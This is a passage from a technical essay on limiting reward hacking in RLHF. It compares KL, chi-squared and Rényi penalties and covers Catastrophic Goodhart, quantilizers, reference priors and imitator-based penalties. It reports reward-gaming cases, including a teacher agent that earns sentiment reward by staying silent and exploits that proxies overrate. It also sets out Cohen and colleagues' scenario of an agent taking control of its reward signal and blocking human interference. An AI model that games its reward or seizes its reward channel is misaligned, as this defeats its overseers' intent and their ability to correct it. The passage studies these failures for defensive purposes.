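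The reply is weakest for responses whose features rarely appeared in the comparisons, where v is large. An exploit may well be such a response. Li and colleagues object that guarantees based on the accuracy of the fitted reward require data coverage that high-dimensional problems rarely provide.

It also assumes that the preference model is correct. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) separates statistical error from bias in a setting where the learner has to infer part of the situation that it cannot observe. Its bound on the reward error includes a statistical term that shrinks as 1/√N, a bias from the learner's mistaken beliefs about the situation, and a bias from regularizing the estimate. In the paper's simulation, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the learner received distorted features. More comparisons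 reduced the statistical error but did not remove the effect of the distortion.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who label responses under shared conditions can err in the same direction on the same kinds of prompts, and that a reward model is likely to learn the resulting bias. In one of its examples, the probability of preferring a response shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this adds log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, to the difference in reward. At λ = 20, that changes the odds between the two responses under the Gibbs policy by a factor of about 11. With 100 comparisons of the pair, the standard error of the observed preference is 0.05, so the shift is hard to distinguish from chance. Collecting 10,000 comparisons reduces the standard error to 0.005 but leaves the shift in place, and the reward model learns it as a real preference.

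Developers can also act on statistical error more directly than through a penalty on departure from π. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace each response's single score with a distribution p of possible rewards, for example from several separately trained reward models. An adversary then tilts p toward low rewards at a KL price. If the price is 1/λ per nat, the response's effective reward is

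−(1/λ)·log E_p[exp(−λr)]

When p is normal, this equals the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. Suppose eight of ten reward models give the exploit a score of 1 and the other two give it 0. The average score is 0.8, but at λ = 20 the effective reward is 0.08, and the exploit is no longer attractive. The normal approximation gives about −0.98, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this excess pessimism but still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of models gives poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance.

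The same paper shows a problem with Korbak and colleagues' view of RLHF as Bayesian inference. If the uncertain reward is normally distributed, averaging the evidence exp(λr) over it gives an effective reward equal to the mean plus λ/2 times the variance. Under this view, when two responses have the same expected reward, the more uncertain one therefore gets more weight, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about reward-model errors would want.

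The pessimistic version depends on the reward models disagreeing where they are wrong. Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles can share failure modes, as one would expect of models trained on the same biased labels. If all ten models score the exploit at 1, the variance is zero and the exploit's effective reward stays at 1.

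## Whether KL is the right measure of departure

When all the reward models in an ensemble share an error, only the penalty for departing from π discourages the policy from exploiting it. KL is one of several measures of that departure, each with its own change-of-measure inequality. The choice among them matters most when the proxy makes rare but very large errors.

### The errors each inequality can handle

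The KL inequality needs E_π[exp(λe)] to be finite for some positive λ, which a heavy right tail rules out.

Chi-squared divergence needs only a finite variance. Write w for the density ratio ρ/π, so that χ²(ρ‖π) is the average of (w − 1)² under π, and let ē and s be the mean and standard deviation of the overestimate under π. Since w averages 1 under π,

E_ρ[e] − ē = E_π[(w − 1)(e − ē)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Here those are χ² and s², so

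E_ρ[e] ≤ ē + s·√(χ²(ρ‖π))

*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) lists this inequality with many related ones. One of them does not subtract the means and gives √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error. This is how the coverage factor arises in Tang and colleagues' bound.

For best-of-n sampling without ties, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The average overestimate is therefore at most about √(n/2) times the root-mean-square error under π. Huang, Block and colleagues construct a case in which best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least 0.17·√n times that error, so √n growth can occur.

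Rényi divergence extends the idea to other powers. For an order α above 1,

D_α(ρ‖π) = log(E_π[w^α])/(α − 1)

Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, then gives

E_ρ[|e|] ≤ exp(D_α·(α − 1)/α)·(E_π[|e|^p])^(1/p), where p = α/(α − 1)

At order 2, p is 2 and D_α is log(1 + χ²). At order 4, p is only 4/3, so the errors can have infinite variance. As α grows, p falls toward 1 and D_α approaches the log of the largest density ratio, which leads to the quantilizer's guarantee. As α falls toward 1, p grows without limit and D_α approaches KL.

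| Measure of departure | What must be finite under π | Density ratio of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL | An exponential average of e | Proportional to exp(λr̂) |
| Chi-squared | The variance of e | Proportional to max(r̂ − t, 0) |
| Rényi, order α | The average of \|e\| to the power α/(α − 1) | Proportional to max(r̂ − t, 0) to the power 1/(α − 1) |
| Largest ratio M | The mean of e, counting underestimates as zero | M above a cutoff, 0 below it |

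The chi-squared policy maximizes E_ρ[r̂] − γ·χ²(ρ‖π), with γ > 0. Setting the derivative with respect to each w(a) to zero gives w(a) = (r̂(a) − t)/(2γ), or zero if that is negative, with t chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove the general form for Rényi divergence, in which the reward's excess over the cutoff is raised to the power 1/(α − 1). As α grows, this power shrinks to zero and every action above the cutoff gets the same ratio, which is the quantilizer. As α approaches 1, the power grows without limit and the policy approaches the exponential tilt of the Gibbs policy.

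### Three budgets compared

Suppose a developer limits departure by each measure in turn, setting the limit just high enough to allow the 0.1-quantilizer. The limits are then 2.3 nats of KL, a chi-squared divergence of 9, and a largest ratio of 10. The table shows the highest probability that a policy within each limit can give to a rare event. The last column shows how many standard deviations of true reward the best policy gains if the proxy is perfect and rewards are normally distributed under π.

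| Limit | Event with prior 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | Gain with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 2.3 nats | 64% | 32% | 20% | 2.15 |
| Chi-squared of 9 | 31% | 3% | 0.3% | 1.87 |
| Ratio of 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1.75 |

Under the KL limit, making an event 10,000 times rarer lowers its maximum probability only from 64% to 20%, because the KL divergence needed per unit of probability grows as the logarithm of the event's rarity. Under the chi-squared limit, the maximum shrinks as the square root of the prior probability, and under the ratio cap it shrinks in proportion to the prior probability. These two stricter limits reduce the gain from a perfect proxy by 13% and 19%, respectively.

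In the three-action example, the best policy with a chi-squared divergence of 9 also has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. It takes the exploit 0.17% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.799. The Gibbs policy with the same KL divergence takes the exploit 5% of the time and earns 0.753.

The chi-squared policy is also less sensitive to tuning. Doubling λ from 20 to 40 raises the Gibbs policy's chance of taking the exploit from 5% to 75%. Dividing the penalty's weight by 29 raises the chi-squared policy's chance from 0.17% to only 2%. With a small enough weight, it would still take the exploit nearly every time.

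### PAC-Bayes bounds with other divergences

The same inequalities produce PAC-Bayes bounds. Let e be the noise in n independent tests, as in the original argument, and suppose that each plan's reward varies across situations with variance at most v. The prior average of e² then has an expected value of at most v/n. By Markov's inequality, it is at most v/(nε) with probability at least 1 − ε, and so for every ρ at once

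E_ρ[r\*] ≥ E_ρ[r̂] − √((1 + χ²(ρ‖π))·v/(nε))

The optimal posterior here has the truncated linear form because that form has the highest average score for a given chi-squared divergence. Luc Bégin and colleagues published PAC-Bayes bounds based on Rényi divergence in 2016. In 2018 Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj proved bounds like the one above. Their bounds need only a few finite moments and sometimes hold for dependent data.

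Such bounds are much weaker than Catoni's when the noise is mild. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans and 200 tests, 1 + χ² is 1,000 for a chooser who always takes the top-scoring plan, and v is at most 1/4. The margin is therefore 5, compared with 0.157 from Catoni's bound. Part of the difference is due to using 1,000 instead of log 1,000. The rest is due to using 1/ε instead of log(1/ε), which is why *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) says that Alquier and Guedj's bounds are not high-probability bounds.

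Later work narrows the gap. For bounded and sub-Gaussian losses, Ohnishi and Honorio give bounds that depend on log(1/ε) and the fourth root of the chi-squared divergence. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) derives bounds for Rényi divergence and any f-divergence, which is the average under π of a convex function of the density ratio. In some special cases, these bounds are tighter than the usual KL bound.

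KL bounds fail when the test noise has a heavy tail. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, suppose each of a million plans gets a score with independent noise that exceeds x with probability exp(−√x). A chooser takes the top-scoring plan 7% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The choice is on average 0.74 nats from the uniform prior, but the expected overestimate is 3.3 standard deviations. With normal noise, the expected overestimate at 0.74 nats would be at most 1.2 standard deviations. If the number of plans grows and the chance of taking the top plan shrinks as one over the logarithm of that number, the KL divergence stays bounded while the overestimate grows without limit.

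When extreme test results come from sampling noise, the chooser can limit their effect and keep KL. Alquier describes how Matthew Holland, in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019), passes each test result through a function that is nearly linear for ordinary values and flat for extreme ones. The resulting KL bound is very similar to the one for bounded losses. This works because an extreme result in one test stands out from the plan's other results. It doesn't correct a reward model that gives a plan the same inflated score every time, because those scores contain no outliers.

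### When the proxy's errors have a heavy tail

Suppose the overestimate of an action drawn from π exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for every t above 1. The mean overestimate is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. Overestimates above a million have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Now let a policy take one of those actions with probability 0.001 and otherwise behave like π. Its average overestimate is at least 1,000 higher, and its divergence from π is

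0.001·log(0.001/10⁻¹⁸) + 0.999·log(0.999) ≈ 0.034 nats

Moving a millionth of the probability onto errors above a billion raises the average error by at least about 1,000 but adds only 0.00005 nats of KL. So no KL limit, however strict, bounds the overestimate. With a KL penalty instead, if the true rewards are bounded, policies that shift probability this way can make the penalized objective arbitrarily high at any λ, and no Gibbs policy exists because its normalizing constant is infinite.

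A chi-squared limit does prevent this. The first policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹². By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, any policy whose average overestimate is 1,000 above the prior's must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.3 million. With a limit of 9, the average overestimate can be at most 2.6 above the prior's.

Chi-squared also fails if the tail is heavier. If the overestimate exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5) under the prior, its variance is infinite, and a fixed limit on chi-squared allows the average overestimate to be arbitrarily large. A limit on the Rényi divergence of order 4 still bounds the average. A ratio cap of 10 also bounds it, at 30, because the average under the prior is 3.

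In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. If reward is heavy-tailed under the prior π, there are distributions with average reward as high as one likes and KL divergence from π as close to zero as one likes. A second theorem shows that if reward is light-tailed under π, a bounded divergence implies a bounded average reward, and the average approaches its value under π as the divergence goes to zero.

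"Catastrophic Goodhart" also shows that the construction works for language models. A model writes text one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over texts, some policy produces it. If the true reward has a light tail and the proxy a heavy one, there are policies with almost no KL divergence from the base model, enormous proxy reward and no more true reward than the base model. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

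In this construction the policy still behaves almost exactly like π, so the optimization is wasted but does little harm. If the large overestimates instead came from disastrous actions that the proxy scored as merely good, the same 0.034 nats could lower the average true reward by 1,000.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent under π, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. This happens because exp(λr̂) is the product of exp(λr\*) and exp(λe), and under independence the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward. As long as both factors have finite averages under π, the Gibbs policy has exactly the same true reward as it would with a perfect proxy at the same λ, although the errors move it further from π.

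Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate it. They also show that optimizing a proxy can fail even when the proxy is unbiased. In their example, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the proxy has random error only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. At the highest proxy scores, nearly every action is a mediocre one with a large positive error, so the average true reward returns to zero, its average under the prior.

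Changing the divergence does not remove every problem with heavy tails. Two more of the paper's theorems cover sampling from π among actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a much heavier tail, the average true reward again returns to its value under the prior as the threshold rises. With a standard normal true reward and the t⁻³ errors above, selecting the top one in a thousand gains about 0.3 standard deviations of true reward, while selecting the top one in a million gains only 0.03. The ratio cap limits the damage from overestimates, but it doesn't make a high proxy reward better evidence of a high true reward.

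### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with Starling. The smaller model's scores on random sequences and Starling's scores on the chat model's responses looked approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random sequences were too, because one plot contained an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

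Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but the chat model's log probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. Sampling only high-scoring responses would raise the average far more at the same divergence.

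This evidence reduces the worry about unlimited gains with almost no KL divergence. But it is evidence about the scores, and Kwa and colleagues infer the tail of the errors from them. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Other researchers have seen true performance fall during optimization, even though these tail tests give no sign of heavy-tailed reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are dependent. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain the success of RLHF so far.

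The three-action example has no heavy tail, since the overestimate never exceeds 1. KL fails there because it lets the exploit's probability grow exponentially with λ.

### Chi-squared penalties for preference data

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for chi-squared on this growth. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 20, the Gibbs policy's density ratio can reach about 490 million. If the penalty is instead the sum of chi-squared and KL, each weighted by 1/λ, the ratio is at most 1 + λ, or 21.

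One of their examples has four actions and n human comparisons of actions drawn from the reference policy. A safe action has probability 1/2 under that policy and reward 1/2. Two rare actions have probability 1/(2n) each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth action has the remaining probability and reward 0. With n = 1,000, the chance that the comparisons include neither rare action is about 14%. The data then can't show which rare action is good, and the fitted reward model may rank the bad one above the good one.

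If the reward model is wrong, a chooser can't expect to find the good rare action, but it could still do as well as always taking the safe one. The Gibbs policy then takes the safe action at most 94% of the time, at λ ≈ 6.9. At twice that λ, it takes the bad rare action half the time. A policy with a pure chi-squared penalty can take the safe action 99.8% of the time, because the weight it gives the bad action grows only in proportion to the score.

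Huang and colleagues turned this into a training method called χPO. It changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on comparisons. Where DPO uses log w, χPO uses w + log w. They prove that, with high probability, the trained policy's shortfall from any comparison policy π\* is at most of order

√((1 + χ²(π\*‖π))·log(N/ε)/n)

where N is the number of policies under consideration. The bound leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and it assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. What matters in it is how well the data cover π\*. Poor coverage of the other policies does no harm, whereas the guarantees for DPO require good coverage of every policy it might choose.

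They tested χPO on summarizing online posts, starting from a model with about a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged each method's summaries against a baseline, and the table gives the win rates averaged over three runs. Here β is the weight on the penalty, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
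| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it keeps working when the penalty is too weak or training runs too long. At the same β it also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. On this evidence, a developer who can tune DPO well would gain little from switching to χPO.

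Later theory also gives reasons to consider penalties other than KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) says that KL doesn't make training robust enough, and analyzes f-divergence penalties as a family. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies how much data a learner needs to nearly maximize the penalized objective. With a KL penalty, the amount must grow in proportion to the density ratio between the optimal policy and the one that collected the data, whereas with a strongly convex penalty such as chi-squared, it doesn't depend on that ratio. But the strongly convex penalty also changes the target policy to one that stays closer to the data, so the result doesn't show which penalty leads to more true reward.

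### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace assumptions about tails with one about correlation. They suppose only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation κ over the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means under the base policy, and call the results P (proxy) and R (true). Their theorem is

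E_ρ[R] ≥ (E_ρ[P] − √((1 − κ²)·χ²(ρ‖π)))/κ

so the penalty that the theory supports is the square root of chi-squared. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation. One can derive the bound by writing R as κP plus √(1 − κ²)·N, where N has variance 1 and no correlation with P under π. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the part of w − 1 that isn't proportional to P gives

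E_ρ[R] ≥ κ·E_ρ[P] − √(1 − κ²)·√(χ²(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[P]²)

If the chooser sets each density ratio to 1 + gP(a) for some positive g, then E_ρ[P] is g and χ² is g². The last term of this bound then vanishes, and the true reward rises by exactly κg standard deviations. This holds however large or badly placed the errors are, provided that the variances are finite and g is small enough to keep every ratio nonnegative. At κ = 0.5, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees the same policy an improvement of only 0.27g.

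In the three-action example, κ is 0.994 and g can be as high as 3.0. Setting g to 3.0 gives the policy with chi-squared of 9, whose true reward is 0.799. For small λ, the Gibbs policy has nearly the same linear form, so it also improves true reward. As λ grows, its density ratios soon curve upward and the guarantee no longer applies.

The linear policy is available only when the chooser can set the probability of each action freely. In tasks with many steps, actions determine which situations come up later, so a policy can stay close to the base policy in its choice of action at each step and still reach very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize divergence between the policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions they visit.

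They compared penalties in five environments with misspecified rewards: simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, RLHF with a larger reward model used as the true reward, and a small gridworld. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
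| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

For a chatbot that gives a single response, action and occupancy penalties are the same, so the RLHF column has no separate occupancy results. In the other tasks, the choice between action and occupancy penalties usually mattered more than the choice of divergence. In the insulin task, neither action penalty improved on the base policy, while both occupancy penalties raised reward about a third above the base policy's. Including a variant that covers only states, there are 13 direct comparisons between KL and chi-squared, and chi-squared had the higher median in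 eight. Its lead in RLHF was 0.13, compared with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng object that developers can't do this in practice, and choose κ by the worst-case reward instead. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited states the base policy never reached. That method estimates density ratios with a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart, and the network had not been trained enough. More training reduced these visits and improved worst-case rewards. Their own method, which optimizes the sharper bound, achieved even higher worst-case rewards.

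### Rényi penalties and artificial heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues compared Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 with KL when the proxy has a heavy tail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Because the small model's scores looked light-tailed, they raised each score's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores far more extreme.

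With KL and the transformed scores, the stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. With Rényi penalties, they usually rose and then leveled off. The pattern was similar in a test where the policy searched for meaningless text that the reward model overrates.

However, all the penalties had the same weight, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher-order penalties were larger as well as different in shape. Comparing the penalties, each at its best weight, would show how much the shape contributes. The theory behind the experiments covers tails that shrink exponentially in a power of t, so for power-law errors like the t⁻³ example, the guarantee has to come from Hölder's inequality.

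### The case for KL

If the errors have light tails, KL gives much tighter bounds than chi-squared. Suppose the overestimate is normal with standard deviation s, and the policy tilts directly toward it until its KL divergence is 2.3 nats. The average overestimate rises by 2.15s, exactly the most the KL inequality allows. The policy's chi-squared divergence is 99, so the chi-squared inequality allows an increase of 9.9s. A developer who relied on the chi-squared bound would give up useful optimization to guard against errors the proxy doesn't have.

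KL is also easier to estimate. It is the average log ratio over the policy's own responses, and the developer already has both models' log probabilities. Chi-squared is the average ratio minus one, and a few responses with enormous ratios can dominate that average. In the normal example, with 1,000 sampled responses, the standard error is about 3% for KL and about 31% for chi-squared.

The difference grows with the length of the text. The KL divergence between two distributions over texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a training algorithm can apply the penalty token by token. Chi-squared divergence compounds instead. If a response has 500 tokens and each contributes an independent chi-squared divergence of 0.02, the total is about 20,000. A limit such as 9 is therefore extremely strict for long responses, even though the exploits that concern developers may involve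 only a few unusual choices.

The Gibbs policy also has a convenient closed form, which lets DPO recover rewards from log ratios. A pure chi-squared policy gives zero probability to every action below the cutoff, so the differences between those actions' rewards can't be recovered from it. Huang and colleagues keep a KL term in χPO for this reason, and their guarantee holds however small the KL term's weight is. The closed form is therefore a reason to include some KL, but it doesn't require KL to be the only penalty.

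Developers can also keep KL and change the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and clipping the scores is a simple way to bound it. Clipping is safe when extreme scores carry no useful information, but otherwise it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to distinguish between very large gains, or between very large losses. Clipping also doesn't help against a moderate overestimate like the exploit's, which is within the normal range of scores. Converting scores to percentiles goes further, because it keeps the Gibbs policy's largest ratio close to λ.

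*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the statisticians' survey, reports that most RLHF systems still used a KL penalty in 2026. It adds that many other regularizers appear in one paper and are gone from the next generation of models, because developers find they can simplify the setup. This is some evidence that KL is good enough in ordinary use, where developers watch for degraded output and stop training early. It is weaker evidence that KL is good enough for longer or harder optimization, where χPO's advantage over DPO was largest.

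## Whether the reference distribution deserves the trust placed in it

The previous section measures every departure from π, and a policy at zero divergence is π itself. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) states that KL-regularized reinforcement learning preserves the base policy while tilting it by the reward. It therefore preserves the base policy's faults too. If a hospital's reference model invents vital signs in 40% of its notes, a policy held to that model will do the same, and a judge that rewards the invented numbers will raise the rate.

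### Tightness and safety

The PAC-Bayes bound holds even if π is a poor prior. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, call the prior "an analytical device" that the learning algorithm may or may not use. In the example with 1,000 plans and 200 tests, if the prior gives the top-scoring plan a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the KL divergence for choosing that plan rises by 6.9 nats. At λ = 126, this widens the margin from 0.157 to 0.212, so the guarantee is weaker but still valid.

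When the proxy is flawed, the chooser also relies on the proxy's errors being small, or harm being rare, under π. The deductions in the quantilizer and KL guarantees both depend on the errors under π, and a small divergence from π does not show whether the chooser has estimated them correctly. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the chooser believes that the average overestimate under π is 0.003 when it is really 0.1. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the chooser subtracts 0.03 from the proxy score, but the correct deduction is 1, which leaves no guarantee.

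A uniform prior is a standard choice in PAC-Bayes. But a uniform distribution over all control settings would be a terrible reference for a power station, because many of those settings could be dangerous.

### Priors built from data

Since a PAC-Bayes prior only has to make the bound tight, the best one puts its probability where the posterior will end up. Rivasplata and colleagues say that a prior fixed without any data is essentially "a wild guess" about where that will be. They review several ways to use data to choose the prior instead.

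The simplest way to get a better reference distribution is to split the data. Suppose a chooser has a million plans and 200 tests. With a uniform prior, the margin is 0.205. The chooser could instead use 100 tests to narrow the list to ten finalists, put a uniform prior on those ten, and score them with only the other 100 tests. This lowers the margin to 0.163. With 1,000 plans, splitting would not help, because the margin without it is already 0.157.

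Another method uses all the data but limits how strongly the prior depends on any one example. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy required that replacing one example change any probability under the prior by at most a factor of e^η, for a small η. This adds about

nη²/2 + η·√((n/2)·log(4/ε))

to the divergence term, along with a small constant. With 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the addition is about 2 nats at η = 0.01 and about 65 nats at η = 0.1.

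Rivasplata and colleagues also prove a bound in which the prior is itself a Gibbs distribution fitted to the full data. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average overestimate is, with probability at least 1 − ε, at most

(1/√n)·(KL(ρ‖π_S) + 2 + 4λ/√n + log((1 + √e)/ε))

where π_S is that Gibbs distribution, with inverse temperature λ. A chooser who uses π_S as the posterior pays no KL at all. With 10,000 tests, λ = 100 and ε = 5%, the margin is about 0.10. Using the same λ, Catoni's bound gives a smaller margin only if the posterior is within about 7 nats of the fixed prior.

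These methods are valid because the bound accounts for the prior's dependence on the data, either by using fresh tests or by adding a term. They correct for luck in the tests, but not for an error that all the tests share. If every test overrates the same plan, the ten finalists will probably include it, and a prior fitted to the scores will favor it.

### Resetting the reference

A similar problem arises if a developer trains in rounds and penalizes divergence from the previous round's model. Tilting by λ ten times gives the same policy as tilting once by 10λ. In the three-action example, ten rounds at λ = 5 produce a policy that takes the exploit 96% of the time. Each round moves the policy at most 0.28 nats from that round's reference, but the final policy is about 8.7 nats from the original reference.

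The developer produced each new reference by selecting for high proxy scores, so the average overestimate under the reference rises from 0.0001 to 0.96. The small divergences are not reassuring, because the later references are less trustworthy than the first. For the penalty to limit proxy error, the developer has to measure divergence from a distribution that someone has checked by means other than the proxy.

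### Human demonstrations

One candidate for the reference distribution is the distribution of actions people take. Carey argues that a good teacher may leave something out of the explicit goal, but must then show it in the demonstrations. For instance, a driving instructor may forget to mention pedestrians but will still stop for them.

Carey's quantilizer experiments were an early test of this idea. In one of the three environments, a car sat between two hills and lost a point for each time step until it finished. The proxy rewarded the car for being far to the right, and an agent trained on the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In pinball, the agent learned to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely.

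The quantilizers beat these agents, but they clearly improved on plain imitation only in the hopping-robot game, at q = 0.01. The amount of data may be part of the reason. Carey had 3,835 recordings of the robot, 901 of the car and 380 of pinball, so the top 1% is about 38 attempts for the robot, nine for the car and four for pinball. A small q makes a quantilizer more selective but leaves it with fewer examples to learn from.

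For language models, the usual substitute for recordings is a model trained on human text. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting such a model to write as a good and extremely capable person trying to accomplish some task. The model might instead write as someone who only believes they are good. Asking for more capability, or selecting more aggressively among the outputs, could also produce a character unlike any human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. A commenter on the essay argues that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the safety lost through selection.

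### Penalties toward a learned imitator

Even if the people in the training data were trustworthy, a model of them might not be. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty toward a model that imitates trusted people can fail to keep an advanced agent's behavior close to what those people would do.

Let τ be the policy of the trusted people, π the imitator, and ρ the policy chosen under the KL penalty. Training the imitator makes KL(τ‖π) small, and the penalty makes KL(ρ‖π) small, but together these do not bound KL(ρ‖τ). Suppose the people never take a certain harmful action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches them. Then KL(τ‖π) is only 0.01 nats. But a policy within 2.3 nats of the imitator can take the action 64% of the time, which makes KL(ρ‖τ) infinite.

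More data can reduce the 1% in familiar situations, but the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns unfamiliar ones. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of human behavior. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes people. This method, called Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed exactly but is a standard model of ideal prediction.

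For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and then acts to maximize reward. Until the event happens, no data can distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the imitator must give the programs that switch about a billionth of the total weight. When the event does happen, the agent can follow the reward-maximizing policy, and the total KL divergence from the imitator this adds is at most 30·log 2, or about 21 nats, however long the agent continues.

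The number of extra bits depends mainly on how simple the reward and the event are to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

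The theorem shows that a policy with near-maximal reward exists within a modest KL budget. Its existence is a safety problem only if the policy would be dangerous and the agent is capable enough to find it. Cohen and colleagues argue for the first condition by considering an agent that could get the highest reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering.

A cap on the density ratio handles this case much better. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of one in a billion, a policy whose ratio never exceeds 10 over whole episodes gives it at most one in 100 million. A policy limited to a KL divergence of 2.3 nats could give it about 13%. However, the cap still lets the policy multiply the imitator's total probability of harmful behavior by up to 10, and nobody knows that total. Cohen and colleagues find that another alternative to KL, total variation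 distance, is much worse. Under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when π imitates people perfectly.

### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also supplied the teacher's reference distribution. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as in ordinary RLHF, but found no good weight for it. A light penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a heavier one kept it from learning at all. They then designed a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode.

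With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the two could exchange many empty replies within one episode. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the pattern. After that, further silence was likely under Mixtral itself, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for all of this, and the agent was silent only part of the time.

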